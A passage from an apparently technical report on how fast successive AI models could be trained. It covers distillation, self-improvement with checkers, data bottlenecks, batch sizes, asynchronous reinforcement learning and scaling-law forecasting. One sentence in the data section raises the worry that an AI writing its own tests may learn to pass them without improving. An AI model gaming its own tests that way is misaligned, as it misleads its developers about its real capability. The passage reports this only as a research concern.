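L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's errors in predicting real text, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate. It is larger for a better teacher and smaller for a student that learns well from ordinary data.

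With a larger student or more tokens, the second term shrinks and the student's error approaches the teacher's. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, so beyond a certain point improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the best choice of teacher also changes with the student's training budget.

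Distillation beats ordinary training only if two conditions hold:

- The teacher already exists, or the laboratory will use it for more than one student.
- The student's training stays below a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size.

Above that amount, ordinary training catches up, because a student trained on real text does not have to copy the teacher's errors. If a laboratory needs only one student and has no teacher, it gets a better model by using all its compute for ordinary training.

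During an intelligence explosion, a laboratory could always use its current best model as a teacher. Distillation could bring a new design up to that model's level, the stage at which retraining from scratch wastes the most time. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes that laboratories will sometimes do this. The scaling law supports the idea, but only for much smaller models that learn from a fixed collection of text. The law may not hold when a student learns from its own writing, because the text changes as the student improves.

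### Cheaper copies and better models

Distillation can produce a copy that takes much less compute to run, which also reduces the compute needed for AI research. If a student needs a tenth as much compute as its teacher, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers. As with more efficient inference, this would speed up research by much less than a factor of ten, and by even less if the student is worse at the work. The laboratory could also test new post-training methods on the student.

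Neither benefit makes the student better than its teacher. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why imitation alone does not lead to improvement. They split the average loss into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + D(q, r)

H(q) depends only on the teacher. D(q, r) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. In the cat example, H is 0.90 and D is 0.04. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts, the copy will too.

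Repeated imitation can also make models' outputs less varied. In the simplest case, each generation learns only the frequencies in N samples from the one before. The chance that two random outputs differ then shrinks by a fraction 1/N per generation, on average. With 100 samples per generation, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Real training usually keeps older data and adds new material, which can prevent this loss.

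Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, although their formula rules it out because its second term is always positive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more striking case in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. They improved a small Olmo model with reinforcement learning until it scored 40% on mathematics problems, then used it to teach the version from before that training. The student reached 51%, and the researchers do not know why.

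A student model that copies its teacher inexactly can score higher than the teacher without having learned anything new. Suppose the teacher's most common answer to a problem is correct, but the teacher gives it only 40% of the time. A student that always gives that answer would score 100% on the problem. A laboratory could not repeat this gain for long, because a model that always gives its most common answer cannot become more consistent.

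### One round with a checker

Improvement can continue if something outside the model separates good answers from bad ones. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on games against itself, but the rules of chess determined who won. It also searched many moves ahead to find better moves than its network would have chosen without searching. It then trained the network to choose those moves directly. For mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can take the place of the rules.

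In one example round, a language model attempts 10,000 problems. At the start, it solves 3,000 easy ones on 80% of attempts, 4,000 hard ones on 10%, and the other 3,000 on none.

1. With one attempt per problem, the model gets 28% right.
2. The laboratory spends more compute and lets the model make 16 attempts at each problem, or 160,000 in total.
3. A checker keeps the correct answers. Almost all the easy problems and 81% of the hard ones have at least one, which makes about 6,260 solved problems.
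4. The laboratory trains the model on one correct answer to each solved problem.

If this raises the success rate on hard problems from 10% to 40%, the score with one attempt rises from 28% to 40%. The new model does in one attempt part of what used to take 16 attempts. Most of the compute goes into writing the answers. If all answers are equally long, writing them takes about eight and a half times as much compute as training on the ones the laboratory keeps.

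Without the checker, the round would not improve the model. On a typical hard problem, 1.6 of the 16 answers are right, so a model that learned to imitate all 16 perfectly would still be right only 10% of the time. The checker also has to be accurate. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, 31% of the answers it keeps for the hard problems will be wrong.

How much later rounds can improve the model depends on whether the training also helps with the problems it never solved. If its success rate on those rises from zero to 2%, another 16 attempts at each will solve about 28% of them, and the model can learn from the new answers. If the rate stays at zero, improvement stops once the model has mastered the other problems.

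Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle in small batches and also makes the wrong answers less likely. SEAL similarly trained a model on the study notes that had led to correct answers.

Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a checker can improve a model more than distillation from a stronger one. On programming problems, reinforcement learning brought a four-billion-parameter model to 46.4%, while on-policy distillation from a stronger model eight times its size brought it to only 28.7% and used more than 100 times as much compute. Distillation from outside teachers also did worse in most of the other comparisons. One exception was mathematics, where distillation did better when the student wrote a single answer per problem, but that advantage disappeared on programming. The students also tended to write longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit.

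A student learned far more easily from a version of itself that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and in mathematics it matched that teacher with a fiftieth of the compute that the reinforcement learning had needed. This saves compute when a laboratory wants to combine separately trained specialists, but not when it wants only a mathematics model, because the teacher is already that model. Liu and colleagues merged two specialists using 5.2% of the compute spent on training them, and four using 8.0%. Including the specialists' training, the two-subject model reached the same score as reinforcement learning on both subjects together with 42% less compute.

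Imitation can therefore produce a model that is better overall than any of its teachers, by combining skills that each teacher learned with a checker. It can also save time, because the laboratory can train the specialist teachers in parallel. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined specialists in this way, and a final stage of reinforcement learning closed the small gap between the student and its teachers. The K2 Team merged the weights of its specialists directly, which took a few minutes, and then spent 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training on fine-tuning to fix the remaining weaknesses.

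### Will there be enough data for successors?

The subtitle of Zenil and colleagues' paper says that self-improvement and a singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. A neural network that does this counts, and they say that developers of current models such as Fable and Astra already use such methods. Their proof is therefore a much stronger objection to training on unchecked output than to what laboratories do, against which it is weak.

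They also show that the share of outside information can shrink towards zero without harm, if it does not shrink too fast. In their model, each generation mixes its predecessor's output with real-world data. If the share of real-world data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only a tenth of the original error remains after nine generations, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

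A more serious worry is that an AI that writes its own tests may learn to pass them without becoming more capable. The rules of chess never change, but an AI that gets better at research in general also needs better tests.

AI-written text is already a large part of some training data. The K2 Team produced about ten trillion tokens of it for pretraining, and its largest model performs comparably to other strong open models. The team also trained on a lot of web text, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen once AI has learned most of what people have written.

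Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that better software reduces the data, as well as the compute, needed to reach a given capability, so an intelligence explosion would not need an ever larger supply of data. Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by turning existing software into training tasks. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to create better examples itself, by thinking longer about each one or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

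An AI's successors might also be worse at using a technique that it has just invented. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, partly because people have written millions of pages and programs about it. A new technique has no such literature, so the laboratory might first have to generate many varied examples, which would add to the preparation time for each generation.

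Forethought expects these problems to slow every step by a similar factor. Suppose the steps would otherwise take 4 months, 3 months, 2.25 months and so on, for a total of 16 months. If each takes 50% longer, the total rises to 24 months, but each step is still a quarter shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

This conclusion depends on the extra work staying roughly proportional. If the burden grew by a third with each step, every step would take four months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought's evidence for a small effect is indirect. In many areas, data quality is already close to that of the best human experts, and progress there may not have slowed.

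*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, presents the views of several sceptics. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of the knowledge needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Each attempt to collect it could take months and might fail the first time, so he expects the delays to add up to several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

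Forethought replies that learning methods transfer well to new fields, even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master both chess and Go. An AI could therefore use digital tasks to develop a more efficient learning method, then apply it elsewhere with much less data. Some of the sceptics' examples, such as running a chip factory, also matter more for the wider economy than for AI software research, where a laboratory can observe its own work and test the results.

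Peter McIntyre's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns the post-training that laboratories do now. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning tasks for several of them, and he says a shortage of human experts slows this work. If developers rush, he warns, "you'll just produce slop". An AI that could design and check these tasks as well as the experts would remove much of the delay, but until one exists, each new round of post-training may have to wait for people as well as chips.

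## Making a training run finish sooner

A laboratory that does need a full training run can try to finish it faster, but according to the second premise, it can't shorten the run much without giving up some of the gain. In the formula for duration, doubling the number of chips halves the time only if utilisation stays the same. On a large cluster utilisation falls, because much of the work has to happen in sequence.

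### Why twice the chips don't halve the time

The updates in pretraining have to happen one after another, so the length of a run is also:

duration = number of updates × time per update

A run on 30 trillion tokens, with 30 million per update, needs a million updates. At five seconds each, the run takes 58 days. Real updates take about this long or longer. Microsoft's updates averaged about eight seconds, and *Dion3* (2026) estimates 16 seconds for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on 2,048 chips.

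A laboratory can make each update faster by dividing the arithmetic among more chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their corrections before the weights change. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within a layer and exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and the chips with later layers wait for results from the earlier ones. As the cluster grows, each chip has less arithmetic to do between exchanges, but the exchanges don't shorten as quickly, so the chips spend more of their time waiting.

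*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model, on up to 4,096 chips. Once the software worked correctly, communication between chips became the main bottleneck.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated the effect for a model with 70 billion parameters but did not check the simulation on a real cluster. Going from 4,096 chips to 32,768 cut the time per update from 2.10 seconds to 0.56, so eight times the chips made the run 3.75 times as fast. Adding more chips brought no further gain. With the same speedup from eight times the chips, the 58-day run would take 15 days and use about twice as many chip-days.

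### The critical batch size

The other way to use more chips is to put more text into each update, so that the run needs fewer updates. Each update uses a sample of text, called the batch, to estimate how the weights should change. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Once the batch is large enough to give an accurate estimate, adding more text reduces the number of updates only slightly. Researchers call the size at which this happens the critical batch size.

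Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and found that a standard formula fits the trade-off well:

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can bring the model to a given error. Dividing by B gives the number of updates:

updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B), where S_min = D_min / B_crit

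At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. With larger batches, the number of tokens keeps rising in proportion to batch size, while the number of updates barely falls.

The table applies this to the 58-day run, assuming its 30-million-token batch is exactly the critical size. The row for eight times as many chips uses the ratio from Min's simulation.

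| Change | Updates | Seconds per update | Duration | Chip-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000,000 | 5 | 58 days | 1 |
| Twice the batch, same chips | 750,000 | 10 | 87 days | 1.5 times |
| Twice the batch, twice the chips | 750,000 | 5 | 43 days | 1.5 times |
| 16 times the batch, 16 times the chips | 531,000 | 5 | 31 days | 8.5 times |
| Same batch, eight times the chips | 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 15 days | 2.1 times |
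| Same chips, half the arithmetic per token | 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 29 days | 0.5 times |

However large the batch, the run would still need 500,000 updates, which take 29 days at five seconds each.

That minimum depends heavily on the critical batch size, and 30 million tokens may be too low an estimate. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. They also quote another team's formula, which gives about 50 million tokens for a run of this length. That team defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens rather than twice as many. By the formula above, the batch size that doubles the tokens would be five times larger, about 250 million. The shortest possible run at five seconds per update would then take about six days instead of 29. This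 estimate extrapolates a long way from a model with 302 million parameters, but Microsoft's use of a batch of 134 million tokens suggests that large batches are workable.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size at different stages of a run. They continued training from saved copies of two OLMo models, tried several batch sizes on each, and looked for the largest that did no noticeable harm. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained a model with a small initial batch and doubled it twice along the way. The model needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and ended with a slightly lower error. This saves time only if the laboratory has enough chips to process the bigger batches as quickly as the smaller ones.

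A shortage of new text would make large batches less useful. When a model trains on the same text many times, it can start to memorise it, and the noise from small batches helps prevent this. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a billion tokens and got the lowest error with batches of about 262,000 tokens, a third to a fifth of the size given by formulas for fresh text. With enough time, a small batch on 16 chips reached a lower error than a larger one on 64.

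Extending the pattern to a 70-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens gives 214 passes through the data, 340 million updates and 22.6 years of training. Min offers this only as an illustration. Rather than train for that long, a laboratory would stop earlier or use larger batches and accept a worse model, which is the kind of sacrifice the second premise describes.

### How much training fits into a fixed time

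The most detailed estimate of these limits is now two years old. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, asked how large a run could be if it had to finish within three months on Nvidia's H100 chips. They found two limits:

- Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data takes so long that utilisation drops noticeably. The laboratory can still add chips, but each one contributes less.
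- Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the run can't finish in time with any number of chips.

The second limit comes from latency, the shortest time in which a chip can complete a calculation and pass on the result, however small the calculation. Each layer in their simplified model needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so:

shortest update = 4 × number of layers × latency

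With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The updates in the example take five seconds, more than a thousand times longer, so latency hardly affects present runs.

The first limit may be much too low. Epoch AI's companion article, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, uses a newer formula for the critical batch size that raises the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the original figure. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

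In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available. A week is a thirteenth of three months, so both limits are about 170 times lower for a one-week run than for a three-month run. The original efficiency limit falls to about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the revised one to nearly 2 × 10²⁸.

The 116-day run in the report's first example, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lies between these two figures. If the newer formula is right, a laboratory could finish it in a week without losing much efficiency. But it would need about 1.65 million chips instead of 100,000, so a shortage of chips is the more immediate obstacle.

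### Reinforcement learning has to wait for its tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a set of tasks before each update. An agent fixing software, for example, reads files, runs commands and revises its solution. In synchronous training, the update starts only after every attempt has finished. If the longest attempt in each batch takes two hours and the updates take almost no time, 2,000 updates take 167 days.

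Attempts of this length are plausible. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, training on tasks at the edge of the abilities of OpenAI's o3 would have involved attempts of more than a million output tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take nearly three hours to generate. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that laboratories will move on to tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive, such as scientific ones.

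Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to shorten the longest one, because the model writes tokens one at a time and has to wait for its tools. *WAR* (2026) describes how a few long attempts can leave many chips idle. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment on software problems, the attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though they had four times as many chips as the updates. The wait can also grow as the model learns. In one case in *Libra* (2026), the average attempt grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500 during training.

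Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting. The model keeps attempting tasks while the training software updates the weights with whichever attempts have finished, so some attempts come from an older version of the model. Researchers measure this lag in updates and usually limit it. With a maximum lag of four updates, five batches of attempts can be in progress at once, so the software can update the weights every 24 minutes when tasks take two hours.

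| Maximum lag | Time between updates | 2,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (synchronous) | 2 hours | 167 days |
| 4 updates | 24 minutes | 33 days |
| 8 updates | 13 minutes | 19 days |

These are best cases, and they require enough chips to run five or nine batches at once. Measured gains are smaller. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that an asynchronous design in which attempts and updates share the same chips was about twice as fast as synchronous training.

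The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that a larger lag between versions slowed early learning, most clearly when the maximum lag was eight updates. Part of the lag was avoidable, because finished attempts sat in a queue while the weights kept changing. When the researchers discarded surplus attempts, starting with the most outdated, the model matched synchronous training with 47.1% less chip time. After the same elapsed time, its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training.

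Asynchronous training can also favour short tasks, because attempts at them finish first. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting several batches' worth of attempts before the first update to give the long ones time to finish.

Other results suggest that training can tolerate a moderate lag. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Nvidia researchers kept training stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight with a 30-billion-parameter model, and for 6,000 updates at a lag of four with a much smaller one. The K2 Team trained its specialists in agent tasks fully asynchronously, according to *K2-Horizon*. Evolution strategies, an alternative to standard reinforcement learning, may suffer even less from lag. They try out many slightly altered copies of a model and shift the weights towards the better ones. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic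 Tasks* (2026) reports that running them asynchronously does almost no harm on long agent tasks.

Asynchronous training shortens the wait by a limited factor, so longer tasks can cancel the benefit. If each attempt took two days, 2,000 updates would take more than 14 months even at a lag of eight. A laboratory would have to make fewer updates, with more attempts in each. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, points out that slow attempts already push training in this direction. This could matter a great deal for AI research, where a single task may include training another model.

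### A shorter run or a stronger model

More efficient algorithms can shorten a run without extra chips, to the extent that the laboratory uses the gain for speed instead of a stronger model. Davidson's N + 1 rule assumes that each doubling of efficiency used this way halves the length of the run.

Cutting the time can be harder than that. Suppose a new algorithm needs only a quarter of the arithmetic because it learns from a quarter of the tokens. By the square-root rule, the critical batch size halves, so a laboratory training at that size needs half as many updates as before, rather than a quarter as many. The run takes half as long on half as many chips, which saves three quarters of the chip-days. Efficiency must therefore double twice to halve the duration, which is the pessimistic version of Davidson's rule, in which N rises by 2. A laboratory that trains well below the critical size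 avoids this problem because it can keep its old batch size.

Bergsma and colleagues found that a laboratory that wants to finish quickly often does best to train a smaller model on more text. Each update then involves less arithmetic, and the extra text raises the critical batch size, so more chips can work on the run at once. With large batches, models with 266 million parameters trained on four times as many tokens per parameter took less time and compute than models with 610 million. Smaller models also take less compute to run, which would help a laboratory that wants many automated researchers.

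### Delays that more chips don't remove

Hardware faults take up a larger share of a run when more chips are used to shorten it. Microsoft lost 51 hours of its 21-day run to failures, restarts and slowdowns. If faults occur at a constant rate per chip, eight times as many chips running for an eighth of the time will have about as many faults. If each fault stops the whole run for as long as before, Microsoft would still lose about 51 hours, in a run with only 57 hours of useful work. Faster restarts and spare chips would reduce the loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their model and expected them to be manageable even with a million chips.

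Other problems appear only at full scale and take engineers time to diagnose. During the Apertus project, a fault in the training software delayed part of the work of calculating corrections and made large-scale pretraining unstable. The engineers had to fix the fault before they could train reliably on 4,096 chips.

Testing also takes time, and extra chips can't always shorten it. A laboratory can run thousands of tests at once, but a test built around a two-day task takes two days. If the model fails, the developers have to retrain it and test it again. According to OpenAI's dates, GPT-4 was released about six months after its training ended, and the whole period after pretraining took 30 days for GPT-5.5, but the dates don't show how much of that time went to safety evaluation. An incident can cause further delay, such as the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in.

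Suppose a laboratory cuts pretraining from six months to one week but still needs 30 days for everything afterwards. A successor then takes 37 days instead of about seven months, so making pretraining 26 times as fast makes the whole process less than six times as fast. The laboratory could save more time by using the new model for research before testing ends, but it would then be relying on a model it had not finished checking for faults.

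## Predicting a large training run from small ones

The fourth premise is that small experiments cannot replace full runs. They do use far less compute. A run with a thousandth of the arithmetic of the 116-day example would take 12 days on 1,000 chips, 1% of the cluster. How far small experiments can replace a full run depends on how accurately they predict its result.

### A formula for the loss

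Developers forecast large runs with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many smaller ones. The best known comes from a 2022 DeepMind study that also produced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As in Microsoft AI's formula for efficiency gain, L is the loss, or prediction error, and E is the part of it that no amount of compute can remove. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

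The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and published values for the five constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in one of the study's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, and the smaller total made it stop before it reached the best fit. The study had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is:

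L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to the most efficient under the corrected formula. To use 1,000 times as much compute at the same ratio, the laboratory multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6.

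| | Small run | Large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 31.6 billion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 632 billion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.357 | 0.107 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.356 | 0.101 |
| Total loss, corrected formula | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Total loss, original formula | 2.53 | 1.98 |

The two formulas predict almost exactly the same loss for the small run, but their predictions for the large run differ by 0.04. According to the corrected formula, the large run would need about 3.5 times as much compute to reach the loss that the original formula predicts. At the present rate, algorithmic progress would take more than a year to make up that difference. A formula that fits small models well can therefore be seriously wrong about a large one.

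The study's main advice, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, still holds after the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms it from the same chart, although the uncertainty is more than 40 times what the DeepMind team reported.

A more recent forecast was much more accurate. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of open models whose developers published a prediction before training the largest one, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Using 300 times less compute than that run, they predicted its final loss to within 0.2%, or 0.004 on a loss of about 2.

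A forecast with an error that small would be good enough for many design decisions. In the large run above, a design with an efficiency gain of 1.3 would lower the loss by about 0.01. A gain of 1.1 would lower it by less than 0.004, so a laboratory could easily miss it unless the errors in its forecasts for the two designs cancelled out.

### How small the models can be

Many researchers distrust results from models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main problem is poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best result for a model with four million parameters, compared with 28.1%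 for one with 134 million.

The team fitted scaling laws to models with four to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Such a search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one chip. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with four million.

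The field took nearly three years to settle whether a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range, should come before or after each block of calculations. Lourie and colleagues then tried to answer the same question using small models. They trained about 1,500 of them, with less compute than five training runs of a billion-parameter model, and reached the accepted answer that the layers should come before each block.

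They did not reach that answer by extrapolation alone. When they fitted a separate value of E for each design, they predicted that the "after" design would eventually win, at sizes far beyond those they had tested, but with one shared value they predicted that "before" would stay ahead. In the Chinchilla example, E makes up 72% of the loss in the small run and 90% in the large one, so a distant forecast depends heavily on a constant that is hard to measure from small runs. The team chose "before" because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had trained. That was sensible, but they also already knew the accepted answer, which a laboratory testing a new idea would not.

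### Copying settings to a larger model

A laboratory can't try 256 combinations of settings on a full-sized model, so it needs settings found on a small model that still work on a larger one. With the usual method, the best settings often change as the model grows. In one experiment, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as a network grew from 256 to 8,192 units per layer.

Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before. With Adam, a common rule for updating weights, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If 100 inputs each have size 1 and every weight moves by 0.001, the sum changes by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same learning rate changes it by 10, which can make training fail.

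Maximal update parametrisation lets engineers tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one. It divides the learning rate of most weights by the width of the layer, and adjusts the starting weights and some other constants to match. Each update then changes a layer's output by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one, so the best settings stay nearly the same.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced this use of the method. It tested 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683, and the search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Training failed when settings were copied without the correction.

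Researchers tuned the training settings on a 40-million-parameter model and copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 168 times as many. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, and the resulting model performed about as well as an original GPT-3 model twice its size. Some of that improvement may have come from the new model's different method of tracking word positions and its more precise arithmetic.

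The experiment shows that the best settings can become stable at a size where the model is still far from its full ability. A small model can therefore be useful for tuning even when it can't do the tasks the large one will do. However, the method doesn't carry over settings that prevent memorisation, such as weight decay, and the best settings may change with the data.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

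Reinforcement learning had no comparable forecasting method until recently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop one. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

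R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A now stands for the ceiling that R approaches, B for how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid for the compute at which the model has made half its total gain.

For the largest run, on a model with eight billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. When the team continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, the success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law, the type of formula common in pretraining, predicted 100% from the same data. The team suggested an error margin of two percentage points, based on how little the ceiling varied across three repeated runs.

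This forecast was accurate, but it extrapolated much less far than Delphi's. The team had to complete half of the run to predict the other half. On the 80 chips they used for many experiments, 100,000 GPU-hours would take 52 days, so they would have waited 26 days for the data. They saved more time when comparing methods, using runs of 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours.

The curve helps with such comparisons because it separates speed from the ceiling. Suppose two methods start at 30%. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% but needs 4,000. With B = 1 for both, the formula gives:

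| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| 6,500 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 50,000 | 54.5% | 62.4% |

A researcher who compared only the scores after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, where small batches looked better early on but large ones reached a higher ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling.

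### When the best choice changes with scale

Rankings can reverse in pretraining too. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through Wikipedia-based text than after 24, but a model with 80 million did better after 24, by a large margin of 0.139 in loss. The best update rule may also change. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares two common rules on models of up to 600 million parameters and finds that the amount of pretraining data affects which one gives better results after fine-tuning.

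Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Data filtering could be one of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which removing low-quality text helped when compute was scarce, but keeping all of it worked best when there was enough compute.

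The opposite mistake is to reject an idea that would have worked. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives an example from film recommendations. Adding the films' genres made the system worse when it trained on a small part of the data but better when it trained on all of it. Performance changed predictably with the amount of training data, so a series of small runs of different sizes could reveal a benefit that a single small run would not show.

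Even a series of small runs can mislead if every run shares the same flaw. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from one of the first scaling laws for language models that parameters should grow much faster than data. Later work traced the error to their small models, their way of counting parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Developers trained several large models on too little text before the Chinchilla study corrected the advice in 2022.

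### Loss and particular skills

A laboratory wants a successor that is better at particular kinds of work, such as AI research, but a forecast of the loss doesn't show which skills will improve. Performance on a long task can change abruptly even if the loss falls smoothly. If a task has ten necessary steps and an AI gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task on 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 60%.

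*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines results from earlier studies and reports that only 39% of tasks improved predictably. On some tasks, performance jumped suddenly, showed no trend or fell before it rose. Averaging may be part of the difficulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the average loss discards information about individual tokens that helps to predict performance on tasks.

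Loss is more useful for choosing between two designs. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when their designs differ. Engineers can then pick the design with the lower loss without knowing which skills it will improve.

Inferring capability from loss fails when the training data changes, because a model trained on easy text may have a lower loss and still be less capable. Better data may well account for much of recent progress, so this is a serious limitation. Researchers can still compare datasets by training small models on them and testing those models on tasks, but many tasks are too hard for small models to show any difference.

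### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements work at every size but help large models far more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much past progress came from such improvements. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and found a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, the total was less than 100 times.

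They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. If the reducible loss (the part above E) is proportional to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, then:

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

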